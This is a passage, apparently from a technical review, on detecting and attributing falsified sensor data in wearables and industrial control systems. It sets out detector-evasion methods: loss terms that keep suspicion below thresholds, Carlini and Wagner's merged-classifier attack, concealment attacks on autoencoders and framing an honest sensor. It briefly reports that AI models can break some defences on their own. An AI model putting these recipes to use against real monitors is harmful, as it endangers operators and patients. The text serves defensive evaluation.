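Tramèr's examples measure distance by how much the pixels change, but the proof works for any metric, meaning any measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of sensors with different readings is a metric. For example, if we change one sensor and then another, the result differs from the original in at most two sensors. Tramèr does not apply the theorem to sensors, so what follows is an inference from it.

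When ε is 2s, a detector that is robust to attacks on any 2s sensors yields a classifier that gives the correct label despite an attack on any s. This matches the rule that 2s + 1 thermometers can detect false readings from 2s of them and correct false readings from s.

For a classifier, however, the theorem guarantees recovery of the correct label but not identification of the attacked sensors. Suppose an attacker falsifies the ankle data of someone who is sitting. The search might reach an accepted input by replacing the wrist data instead. The label would still be "sitting", as the theorem guarantees, but the operator would inspect the wrong device. This can happen because many different wrist and ankle readings are compatible with sitting, whereas in the tank example the state determines what each gauge should read.

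By the theorem, guaranteeing recovery from an attack on any one of the three wearable devices would require each device alone to distinguish every pair of activities. The model trained on the chest device could not distinguish standing from sitting. If that information is missing from the chest data, and the wrist data suggest standing while the ankle data suggest sitting, the operator cannot tell which is correct, as with two thermometers that read 20 and 30.

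Yet the feature-removable model usually flagged the attacked device. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers every possible attack, including one that sends genuine recordings of another activity. The attacks in those experiments were less convincing, and such attacks can leave inconsistencies even when the devices overlap too little to guarantee identification. More overlap still helps in practice, since the odd-one-out network did best when any two inputs were nearly enough for the task.

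### Weaker attackers and extra information

The counting rules assume that attackers can coordinate their false readings. If they act separately, fewer honest sensors may be enough. Suppose three attackers falsify three of five thermometers without coordinating, and the readings are 20, 20, 25, 30 and 35. The two honest sensors are in the minority, but they are the only ones that agree.

The rules also treat every sensor as equally open to attack and use only the readings. One thermometer that no attacker can reach is enough to check any number of others. Noise fingerprints and random challenges can provide evidence about a single sensor, so they may break a tie that the readings alone cannot.

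The idea does not require exact linear equations. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) covers nonlinear systems. Its condition, like that of Lee and colleagues, is based on whether the state is still determined after some sensors are removed, and the 2015 paper requires this for every possible choice of removed sensors. This may be difficult to check for a camera or a microphone, since no simple equation relates their data to the scene.

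Limiting the size of the attacker's changes, instead of the number of sensors they can alter, allows a different guarantee. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider that Tramèr's construction takes too much computation to use, and instead use the margin, the gap between a classifier's two highest scores. An altered input that changes the classifier's answer has crossed the boundary between two classes, where the margin is zero. If the margin can grow by at most 2 for each unit of distance and the attacker can move the input by at most 0.5, the margin of the altered input is at most 1. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of 1 or less will therefore catch every such attack.

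The method also rejects clean inputs with small margins. On one standard image classifier, a version of the method rejected 93.6% of clean images. Training the classifier on adversarial examples reduced this to 32.2%, and the method still detected at least 99% of attacks. For ordinary classifiers, the researchers have to estimate how fast the margin can grow, so the mathematical guarantee covers only some of the attacks that the method rejects. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can set an ankle sensor to any value.

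Computing power matters as well. Pasqualetti and colleagues give the attacker an unlimited amount, but Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, limit both sides. They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of two things:

- an attack that misleads every defender who has less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power, while the defender flags the attacker's inputs about as often as normal ones
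- a defence that every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's computing power either fails to fool or cannot use without changing how often the defence flags inputs

The guaranteed effects can be small. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 21% of inputs, and the defence may count as successful if its flag rate differs by only 0.1 percentage points. The theorem also does not show which of the two exists for a particular task, so a designer cannot use it to decide whether a given set of sensors can be defended.

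## Can an attacker who knows the detector avoid it?

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker tried to cause a wrong output and ignored the detector. An attacker who has a copy of the detector, or has read the paper that describes it, can design the adversarial example with the detector in mind.

Suppose this attacker controls the ankle device of the wearable system. The attacker may want the recogniser to output "cycling" for someone who is sitting, without the detector raising an alarm. Another possible aim is to make the detector flag an uncompromised sensor, such as the wrist device. If the operator then disconnects that device, the system depends more on the false ankle data. The attacker may also want to trigger so many alarms that the operator stops checking them.

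### Adding the detector to the attack

The attacker in the wearable experiments trained the attack generator to make ℓ(f(x′), C) small, where ℓ falls as the recogniser f gives the chosen activity C a higher probability. Let D(x′) be the detector's suspicion score and τ the threshold for an alarm. An attacker who wants no alarm can instead minimise

ℓ(f(x′), C) + c × max(D(x′) − τ, 0)

The added term is zero at or below the threshold, so the attacker gains nothing by looking more normal than necessary. The constant c sets the term's weight. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.5 and c is 2. One candidate input has a loss of 0.1 and a suspicion score of 0.9, and another has a loss of 0.4 and a score of 0.5. The first has the lower loss, but the added term raises its total to 0.1 + 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.9. The second's total stays at 0.4, so it is the better choice for the attacker.

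The attacker can use the same approach for the other two aims. If the detector scores each device separately, the attacker can reward a high score for the wrist and a low one for the ankle. To cause a flood of alarms, the attacker can reward any score above the threshold and drop ℓ, because the output doesn't have to be wrong.

An attack can fail because no input both fools the model and evades the detector, or because the attacker's search doesn't find one. Most attacks search by following gradients, so a detector with unhelpful gradients may pass a test that it would fail against a better search.

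### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors for image classifiers, drawn from seven papers, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did much worse than their designers had believed even when the attacker didn't know about them, because the original tests had used weak attacks. One had caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images.

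An attacker who knew the detector could defeat all ten. Where the detector was a separate neural network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier by adding an extra class, "adversarial", with the score

(Z_D + 1) × the highest ordinary class score

Z_D is positive when the detector classifies the input as adversarial. If the highest ordinary score is 10, the extra class gets 15 when Z_D is 0.5, which makes it the output, but only 5 when Z_D is −0.5. An attack that makes the merged classifier output an ordinary wrong class therefore also evades the detector. One detector had caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but the attack on the merged classifier succeeded every time. The average size of the change, measured as a distance between images, rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. An attacker who had to train a substitute on different data still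 succeeded 98% of the time.

Another detector relied on the fact that altered digits made more use of certain pixel combinations that hardly ever vary in genuine ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference, which had seemed intrinsic to adversarial examples, to the blank borders of the digit images, which the attacks had slightly changed. Attacks that did not change those combinations went undetected, and the difference did not exist in colour photographs.

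The detector that held up best classified each image about 30 times, with different random parts of the network switched off, and raised an alarm if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. An evaluator who stopped there might have declared it robust. They found that their objective did not suit a gradient search, replaced it with the average loss over many fixed versions of the network, and succeeded 98% of the time. On colour photographs, the changes had to be about five times larger, though people still could not see them. They called this the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken".

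It is also the detector most similar to the feature-removable model (FRM), which leaves out sensors instead of internal parts of the network. But every version of the network in that detector still received the altered image, so the attacker could make them all give the same output. The FRM does one run without any of the attacker's data.

Carlini and Wagner advised designers to test detectors with strong attacks, including attacks on the detector itself, and on more than handwritten digits. They also asked designers to publish their code and report both error rates, ideally with the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

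### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors have the same weakness. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used detectors' own scores to attack them. They tested four detectors, two that used the classifier's outputs and two that used its internal activity. On three image datasets, between 97% and 100% of successful attacks got past the detectors. On one dataset, a random attacked image looked more suspicious than a random clean one no more than about 3% of the time, so the attacks had made images look more normal than clean ones.

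Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector is a second network, the verifier, which raises an alarm if it gives a low probability to the classifier's answer. They trained it on attacks designed to fool both networks. With false alarms on about 5% of clean images, it missed 51–57% of attacks that limited the change to each pixel. A version without this training missed 99.8%. The protection did not extend reliably to attacks that limited the total change to the image instead. The verifier missed about 95% of those on two datasets and 38% on the third. They did not test attacks that change a few values by any amount, as a sensor-level attacker can.

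Defences for language models have done no better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes two studies from 2025. In one, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve defences, and in the other they succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences tested. The paper argues that lasting defences rely on something the attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

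Patches are closer to sensor-level attacks because they alter only one part of an image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attackers who knew the defence easily bypassed one, SAC, but barely affected another, PAD. It attributes PAD's resistance partly to a complex image-segmentation model that makes gradient-based attacks hard to optimise. Carlini and Wagner's failed first attack is a reason for caution, since a better objective might still defeat PAD.

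*SpaNN* (2025) tests an attack designed to evade its own patch detector. The attack also weakened ObjectSeeker, a defence that masks parts of the image regardless of their content. *SpaNN* concludes that ObjectSeeker's detection rate depends on how effective the attack is. The same should be true of detection by leaving out sensors, because removing a weaker attack's data changes the result less.

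Some defences make an adaptive attack harder. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the series of similar queries an attacker sends while probing a closed model. An adaptive attack called OARS succeeded against it only by adding a lot of noise, which the paper says defeats the purpose of the attack. That objection is fair for a photograph, but an attacker who falsifies accelerometer data may not care how the data look to a person.

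Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, which gives defenders some protection, but they should not count on attackers lacking that skill now that language models can break some defences by themselves. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) measured how often models could do this with defences against adversarial examples. Its agent broke 13% of the real defences, and a stronger model broke 21%. Those figures date from March 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

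### Hiding an attack from a plant's detector

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who has already disturbed a water system and wants to hide the disturbance. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal readings. It raises an alarm when the average squared difference between the actual and reproduced readings is too large.

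If the attacker has a copy of the detector, the attack works as follows:

1. Find the component with the largest error.
2. Try other values from that component's normal range and keep one that lowers the error.
3. Repeat until the average error is below the alarm threshold or the attempts run out.

An operator who ranks suspects by raw error starts with the same component, so this attack removes the evidence the operator would check first.

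A different attack needs no access to the detector. The attacker trains another autoencoder on recorded normal data, then passes the abnormal readings through it to make them look more normal. Altering the readings this way takes about five milliseconds or less.

The table gives the detector's recall during attacks on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 components, and on part of the WADI testbed with 82. In the last three rows, the attacker could falsify only the components connected to one controller.

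| Concealment | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay of normal data, all components | 0 | 0.07 |
| Search with a copy of the detector, all | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Attacker's autoencoder, all | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay, one controller | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Search, one controller | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Attacker's autoencoder, one controller | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Replaying old readings for every component is simple and very effective, but replaying them for only some can backfire because they contradict the true readings from the rest. In BATADAL tests with hand-picked sets of components, partial replay raised recall above its original level unless it covered at least 40 of the 43 components. Replaying the components on one controller, however, lowered recall. The extra alarms were accidental, but they suggest that an attacker could deliberately trigger many alarms by replaying a few well-chosen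 sensors.

Erba and colleagues also tried both of their attacks on the working testbed, giving the attacker control of all the readings. The detector had caught four of five physical manipulations without concealment, but it caught none when the attacks concealed them.

*No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) assumes an attacker with even less information, who prepares the false readings in advance without a model of the plant or knowledge of the alarm threshold. In the simplest version, the attacker reports each component's average value throughout the attack.

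| Detector | Recall without concealment | Recall with constant average readings |
|---|---|---|
| PASAD, which checks one sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Rules learned from normal operation | 0.47 | 0.0005 |
| Predictions for one sensor, with a cumulative sum | 0.28 | 0 |
| Classifier that compares three sensors over time | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The learned rules failed because most of them describe how components respond to events, so few apply when nothing seems to happen. Falsifying only four of 43 components reduced the recall of the detector that uses these rules to 0.01. Erba and Tippenhauer had to use published descriptions to rebuild this detector and the one with the cumulative sum, so the originals might have done somewhat better.

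The classifier resisted evasion because it compares the sensors with one another and with their values 100 time steps later. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without either comparison, constant readings evaded it. Replaying readings from all three sensors also evaded it, but replaying two lowered recall only to 0.77, so one unaltered sensor was enough to detect most of those attacks.

Attacks can also transfer between detectors. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) created adversarial examples using a substitute model and tested them against six anomaly detectors. On data from electric-vehicle chargers, one detector's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.75 with moderate changes and to 0.51 with the largest. Existing methods for detecting adversarial examples did not work consistently across models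 and attacks, though training with a few slightly altered examples helped.

### Staying below a residual threshold

A cumulative sum catches many slow biases, but an attacker who knows its allowance for normal residuals can keep the residuals below that allowance. If the allowance is 0.2 m and the attacker keeps the GPS residual at 0.19 m, the sum never grows.

The position estimate still drifts. If the filter moves its estimate halfway towards each GPS reading, every step adds 0.095 m of error. At one step a second, the error reaches 5.7 m in a minute. This calculation ignores noise and any other sensor that measures position, both of which would force the attacker to shift the estimate more slowly.

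So a residual test may limit the speed of an attack without preventing it. Erba and Tippenhauer describe earlier work by Urbina and colleagues that measures detectors by the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time. Tests that accumulate evidence did better on this measure than tests that judge each residual separately.

For vehicles, the evidence depends on the assumed attacker. Erba and colleagues cite several stealthy attacks that succeeded against vehicle detectors based on control models and Kalman filters. Erba and Tippenhauer note that two research teams disagreed about how well Kalman filters resist such attacks because the teams assumed different threats. Dash and colleagues tested a slow bias that pushed a simulated drone off course before the alarm went off.

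### Making the explanation blame an honest sensor

An attacker who can't avoid the alarm may still be able to mislead the operator about its source. The tank model used earlier to compare attribution methods shows how. It predicts that the level will stay the same and that the next outflow will be 0.8 × the level + 0.2 × the last outflow, where 0 is the average for both.

Suppose the tank is too full, with a true level and outflow of 3, and the attacker hides this by reporting an average level of 0. The model's prediction for the level matches the false reading. But it predicts an outflow of 0.6 while the flow meter reports 3, so the squared error for the outflow is 2.4² = 5.76.

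| Component | Reading | Raw error | Size of gradient score | Fall in error after replacement with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor (attacked) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow meter (honest) | 3 | 5.76 | 2.88 | 5.76 |

All three methods attribute the anomaly to the flow meter. The gradient method multiplies the gradient by the reading, which is zero for the false level, and the replacement method replaces one average value with another. The conditional method of Mishra and colleagues would again produce a tie.

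This example is invented, but its false reading is the constant average that Erba and Tippenhauer used, which requires no optimisation. A more capable attacker could keep the attacked sensor's attribution score low by adding it to the attack's objective. The attribution studies described earlier did not test such an attacker.

### Is there a signal that no attacker can avoid?

Kurniawan and colleagues designed the FRM with this history in mind. Citing Carlini and Wagner, they argue that earlier detectors failed because they relied on features an attacker could change. They say an attacker can't avoid the signal the FRM uses, because an attack succeeds only if the false readings change the output. Leaving those readings out should therefore change it back, and the attacker has no control over the output computed without them.

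The argument needs four premises:

- The attacker cannot alter the outputs computed without the attacked group.
- The remaining sensors rule out the false activity.
- All the attacked sensors belong to one tested group.
- Leaving out honest sensors changes little.

The claim about the attacker's reach is sound for the wearable system. The omitted readings cannot affect the FRM's result. The attacker can still choose when to attack, but cannot change the data from the chest and wrist devices.

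This premise alone implies a limit on undetected attacks. Let t be the score that the FRM gives the false activity without the attacked group. The algorithm flags that group if the score with all sensors differs from t by more than the threshold β. An attacker confined to one tested group therefore cannot raise an inspected activity's score above t + β without that group being flagged. For example, if β is 0.1 and the chest and wrist data give cycling a score of 0.03, the attacker can raise it undetected only to 0.13, which is too low to be useful. None of the ten detectors from 2017 came with a comparable limit.

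*The remaining sensors may not rule out the false activity.* If t is high, the limit gives little protection. Suppose cycling scores 0.75 with all sensors and 0.68 without the ankle. The difference is 0.07, so the algorithm does not flag the ankle.

A score of 0.68 is weaker independent support for cycling than it sounds, because the FRM's training rewards it for including doubtful activities. By the earlier formula for an ideally trained FRM, 0.68 corresponds to a probability of only about 10%, and 0.75 to about 13%. The attacker only needs the honest sensors to leave some room for doubt.

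Kurniawan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the false activity scores above 0.60. To reach that score while staying within β, the attacker needs a t of at least 0.50, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. The FRM can output several activities at once, so the true activity may also keep a high score. Whether the attack does any harm then depends on how the system handles a list such as "sitting or cycling".

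An attacker with a copy of the FRM could search for activities that it confuses when one device's data is missing. The model's results on clean data suggest where to look. Without the ankle device, its precision for climbing stairs was 0.71, so 29% of the data it labelled as climbing came from other activities. Precision was 0.76 for sitting without the wrist device and 0.75 for knee-bending without the chest device. The search is harder if the attacker needs one particular wrong activity than if any will do.

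*The attacked sensors may not all belong to one tested group.* If the operator tests one device at a time, a sound that affects all three accelerometers leaves false data in every run, and the attacker could train the generator to keep the false activity's score high whichever device is missing. Testing the three accelerometers as another group would counter this particular attack.

*Leaving out an honest sensor may change the score a lot.* In some of the published attacks, the method flagged all three devices, although the attacker had not tried to cause this. An attacker could deliberately make the method flag an honest device. Suppose the false readings come from the ankle, and cycling scores 0.75 with all sensors, 0.68 without the ankle and 0.50 without the wrist. The drops are 0.07 and 0.25, so the method flags only the wrist.

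The attacker does not control how the model combines the readings. Such scores may be impossible to produce for many activities, but the algorithm does not rule them out.

### Two gaps in what the algorithm inspects

The algorithm also misses some attacks because it inspects only some activities. These gaps, like the examples above, follow from its published rules, but Kurniawan and colleagues did not test attacks designed to exploit them.

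The algorithm inspects only activities that score above α. Kurniawan and colleagues set α to 0.7 when they varied β, but set the threshold for a successful attack at 0.60. If an attacker raises the cycling score to 0.65, the attack succeeds, but the algorithm doesn't inspect cycling. It would raise no alarm even if the score fell to 0.01 without the ankle sensor.

The best settings missed fewer than 3% of attacks, so few of the tested attacks can have landed in this gap. The generator's training rewarded a higher score for the chosen activity and gave no reward for landing in the gap. An attacker who knew the threshold would stop raising the score at 0.65.

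An attacker may also want only to hide the true activity. The algorithm misses such an attack if no activity scores above α, but it can also miss one when another activity remains on the list. Suppose the true readings give high scores to both sitting and standing, and the attacker suppresses only sitting, the true activity. The algorithm then checks standing, whose score may hardly change when the attacked device is left out. The score for sitting would recover in that run, but the algorithm does not check it because sitting is not on the list.

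The attacker in the experiments did not try to evade the detector, so the high recall shows only that ordinary attacks leave the expected signal. An attacker who knows the detector might still be able to weaken it.

### Possible repairs

The gap between 0.60 and 0.70 is easy to close by setting α no higher than the score at which the system acts, so that the algorithm inspects every activity the system would act on.

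Raising both thresholds would also make β harder for an attacker to exploit. If the system acted only on scores above 0.95, an undetected attack would need t to be at least 0.85. By the same formula, the false activity would need a probability of about 22% based on the remaining sensors, instead of 5%. But the system would ignore more genuine activities when the evidence is weak.

To catch attacks that hide the true activity, the algorithm could also look for activities whose scores rise when a device is left out. This would probably cause false alarms, because the FRM learns during training to raise the scores of other possible activities when information is missing.

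The operator could list pairs of devices as groups to address attacks on several devices, though each pair leaves only one device to judge the activity. The algorithm could rank the devices by the size of the drop and report the ranking to make framing harder, but an attacker could try to manipulate the ranking too.

The extra sensors that Kurniawan and colleagues suggest would lower t for activities that are hard to tell apart with the current devices. If the operator can secure only some devices, the best ones to secure are those whose loss would make the most activities hard to identify.

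The FRM could also train on attacks that target its own comparisons, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier did. Their results suggest that this would help against similar attacks and perhaps not against others. Whichever repairs the operator chooses, the test should use an attacker who minimises

ℓ(f(x′), C) + c × Σ max(|f_C(x′) − f_C(x′ without r)| − β, 0)

where f_C is the score for the chosen activity and the sum runs over every tested group r. This attacker tries to produce the false activity while keeping every difference below β. To test for framing, the evaluator would remove the wrist's term from the sum and reward a large difference there instead.

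## How would these detectors perform in daily operation?

Researchers supply the attacks in an experiment, but in daily use a detector would run for weeks on data that nobody has falsified. Nearly all its alarms could then be false, even if it seldom makes a mistake.

### Twenty-two false alarms an hour

Each window of *MHEALTH* data lasts ten seconds, so an hour contains 360 separate windows. At its best settings, the feature-removable model (FRM) of Kurniawan and colleagues caught at least 97% of attacks, with a false positive rate of up to 0.06. At a rate of 0.06, one person wearing the three devices would set off about 22 false alarms an hour (360 × 0.06).

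Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

share = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of windows that an attacker has falsified, d is the share of falsified windows that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. If p is one in 10,000, d is 0.97 and f is 0.06, the share of alarms that come from real attacks is 0.000097 / (0.000097 + 0.059994), or 0.16%. The operator would check about 620 alarms to find one attack. Catching every attack would raise this share only to 0.17%, because almost all the alarms come from clean windows.

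The next table keeps d at 0.97 and varies the other two numbers.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms if 1 window in 100 is false | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 22 an hour | 14% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 0.001 | 9 a day | 91% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 1 a day | 99% | 91% | 49% |

Identification is also less precise when attacks are rare. The FRM's precision of 0.72 covers only real attacks, but in a false alarm none of the flagged sensors has been attacked. If one window in 10,000 is attacked, and real and false alarms flag the same number of sensors on average, only about 0.1% of all flagged sensors would have been attacked.

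When attacks stand out, a stricter threshold can reduce false alerts while missing few additional attacks. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, tested a detector for floods of traffic that overload a plant's network. At 340 decisions a second, a threshold chosen to allow 1% false alarms would produce about 7,400 false alerts an hour. If one decision in 1,000 involved an attack, 14% of alerts would be real. Allowing only 0.1% would cut false alerts to 313 an hour and raise the share of alerts that are real to 79%. The share of attacks missed rose only from 0.08% to 0.11%. One falsified ankle device is much harder to notice than a flood, so a stricter threshold would probably cause a larger increase in missed attacks for the FRM.

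The operator could instead wait for several alarms in a row. Requiring three would delay detection by 20 seconds and, if false alarms were independent, reduce them from 22 an hour to about two a day. But false alarms tend to cluster. Alemayehu and colleagues found most of theirs in a few of 17 recordings, and someone doing an unfamiliar exercise could trigger the wearable detector for minutes at a time.

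Another option is to check fewer inputs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that a defence can limit its checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are more likely. A health monitor might run the detector only before it calls an ambulance.

### The cost of testing combinations

If an attacker controls one of n risk groups, the FRM needs n leave-out runs in addition to the run with all sensors. If the attacker could control any number of groups, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to consider.

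| Groups | One attacked | One or two attacked | Any number attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (wearable devices) | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 (wearable sensors) | 8 | 36 | 255 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |
| 51 (components of the SWaT plant) | 51 | 1,326 | about 2.3 quadrillion |

Alemayehu and colleagues' model takes 2.9 milliseconds to judge a window on a small industrial computer. If an FRM for SWaT were as fast, it could try leaving out every component, one at a time, in 0.15 seconds. Trying every pair as well would bring the total to about four seconds. Testing every combination would take roughly 200,000 years, so a large plant needs risk groups or a small limit on how many components may be false.

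More tests also mean more false alarms. Suppose each leave-out test wrongly flags 2% of clean windows, independently of the others. Three tests would raise an alarm on 6% of clean windows, 11 tests on 20%, and 51 tests on 64%. Real tests share most of their data, so the increase should be smaller. But leaving out two groups removes more uncorrupted information than leaving out one, which makes each test less reliable.

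### Why faults and weather look like attacks

When a detector finds a real anomaly, the cause may be a fault, such as a loose wire, rather than an attack. In *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers, and 18 had no way to tell an attack from a fault. The difference matters because a plant often keeps running while the maintenance team investigates an ordinary fault, whereas an attack may lead the operators to shut it down for hours. In one water-distribution testbed, a statistical detector could not tell the pressure readings during a leak caused by an attack from those during a similar fault.

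Ahmed and colleagues expect faults to be abrupt and short, and attacks to last longer because the attacker wants to do damage. They also expect an attacker to change several devices at once to hide the attack. Neither pattern reliably distinguishes attacks from faults, because a worn sensor can drift for months and a heatwave can distort many sensors together. An attacker can also wait for such a disturbance. Xu and Li warn that attackers may use natural drift to conceal their changes.

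Communication problems can also be mistaken for attacks. In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) simulated the same industrial process with wired and wireless connections. On one link, messages arrived about 46 milliseconds apart in both cases, but interference on the wireless channel made the spacing four times as variable. A detector that checks message timing cannot tell this interference from an attack.

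Missing data are very common in health monitoring, according to *Designing deep neural networks robust to sensor failure*. If the chest device's battery runs out, a test that leaves out the ankle device has only the wrist device's data for identifying the activity.

Evidence other than the sensor readings can help distinguish faults from attacks. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. Failures are rare, so a classifier has few examples of each cause, and noise disrupts methods based on physical laws. Analysts in the industry therefore also examine computer logs, which takes a lot of manual work. Ahsan and colleagues automate part of this work by tracing how a measurement passes through the control software to a command, then matching the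 logged events to known patterns. They tested the method on five cases, including one chosen to show how it can lead to the wrong cause.

In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) place one detector beside the controller and another at the plant. They prove that faults and falsified signals affect the two detectors' residuals differently, but have tested the idea only in simulation.

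### Three causes in a simulated oilfield

*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, from September 2026, measures how well a system can separate the causes and what its mistakes cost. The simulated site has four wells that feed one pipe, with 15 instruments for pressure, temperature and flow connected through three gateways. Each run lasts 72 hours and may contain one of three causes:

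- **Fault:** a sensor drifts, sticks, jumps, scales its readings wrongly or becomes noisy. Most faults affect one sensor.
- **Environment:** heat, dust or both distort two to eight sensors.
- **Attack:** someone adds an error, replays old data or falsifies several readings so that the flows still add up. Most attacks affect several sensors on one gateway.

Wells also open, close and surge in normal operation, so a change alone is not suspicious. A physical model fitted to normal data checks 12 relations, such as whether the four flows add up to the flow in the shared pipe. A classifier then uses six hours of residuals and other data to estimate the probability of each cause and of normal operation. The researchers set the alarm threshold to produce one false alarm every 20 days.

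| Cause | Detected | Median delay | Correct label at the alarm | Correct six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Environment | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

The system detected attacks soonest but labelled them least accurately, getting 58% wrong when it raised the alarm. At that point the data contained only a small part of the attack, which resembled a fault. The simulator also made some cases almost impossible to tell apart by giving single-sensor faults and attacks similar shapes and sizes.

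A wrong label matters because each one leads to a different response. The researchers assigned these illustrative costs:

| True cause | Send maintenance | Escalate to security | Ask an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Fault | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Environment | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Attack | 50 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose the classifier gives a fault a probability of 0.5, an attack 0.3, and environment and normal operation 0.1 each. A fault is the most likely cause, but sending maintenance has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 16.3. The expected loss is 5.8 for escalating and 3.9 for asking an analyst. So it may be best to respond to a possible attack even when a fault is more likely.

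The next table gives the average cost per run. The first cost column weights the four conditions equally. The second assumes 88% of runs are normal, 5% contain a fault, 5% an environmental effect and 2% an attack.

| Rule | Equal weights | Mostly normal |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest cause | 8.80 | 1.34 |
| Escalate every alarm | 4.28 | 1.59 |
| Choose the lowest expected cost | 3.74 | 0.95 |
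| The same, with an analyst available | 3.18 | 0.81 |
| The same, six hours after the alarm | 2.56 | 0.74 |

With equal weights, acting on the likeliest cause cost twice as much as escalating every alarm. When most runs were normal, acting on the likeliest cause cost slightly less, because there were fewer attacks to mislabel and more harmless alarms to escalate. The attack rate therefore affects how to respond as well as how many alarms are real. In each of the 144 combinations of costs and attack rates that the researchers tried, some version of the cost-based rule had the lowest cost, though sometimes by a small margin.

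The table omits the damage an attack can do while the detector waits to decide. The researchers estimate that deciding at once is better if an attack in progress does more than 0.23 to 0.50 units of damage an hour, which is less than 1% of the loss from missing it altogether. Many attacks would do more damage than that. The version with an analyst also sent 55% of the runs with an anomaly to review, which a small team might not be able to handle.

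The system also depended heavily on its fitted model. When the researchers moved it unchanged to a second simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments, it labelled every alarm an attack and raised a false alarm about every two days. Refitting the physical model to 60 normal runs from the new site restored its accuracy, but at 72 hours each, those runs amount to six months of data.

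An attacker who falsified seven sensors while keeping the physical relations nearly intact escaped detection 55% of the time. The system classified only 2% of these attacks as attacks. An attacker who also accounted for the delay with which the wells heat up and cool down might do better.

All these results come from a simulator, so they depend on how its designers made faults and attacks differ. The system also identifies the cause but not the sensor. An operator would need to know both, because a correctly identified sensor may be broken rather than attacked.

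### Where the detector runs

An ankle device cannot check its readings against the wrist's unless the two sets of data meet somewhere. Xu and Li's review of detection in sensor networks, published in August 2026, considers how limits on computing power, energy and delay affect where each check can run:

- A sensor can do simple checks on its own readings, but continuous monitoring may drain its battery.
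- A gateway, which collects data from nearby devices, can compare sensors and look for changes over time.
- A cloud server can run large models and study long-term trends, but sending data there takes time and exposes private information.

Under this division, most sensor identification methods belong on a gateway or server, but all the sensors behind one gateway then form a single risk group. Xu and Li also warn that an attacker may forge the suspicion scores that devices send each other.

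Large models can need more memory than even a powerful computer has. Lenz and colleagues tried a language-model detector on data from SWaT, but monitoring the whole plant needed more than their 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. When they monitored the plant's stages separately, the detector raised alerts almost constantly on all but one stage.

Running time is only part of the delay before an alarm. Alemayehu and colleagues also count the time needed to export the data and to fill the window with data from the attack. In the wearable system, a window takes ten seconds to fill entirely with false ankle readings, far longer than a small model takes to process it. The oilfield system uses six-hour windows, so a faster computer would hardly shorten its delays.

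Xu and Li advise measuring the worst delay as well as the average, because a real attack can cause a rush of alerts that overloads the computer. They also recommend checking the detector again after any change to the model or the devices' software, since either can make the old thresholds wrong. A system that keeps learning should not add suspicious data to its record of normal behaviour until someone has confirmed what happened. Otherwise, a patient attacker could train it to accept false readings.

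### How researchers test detectors

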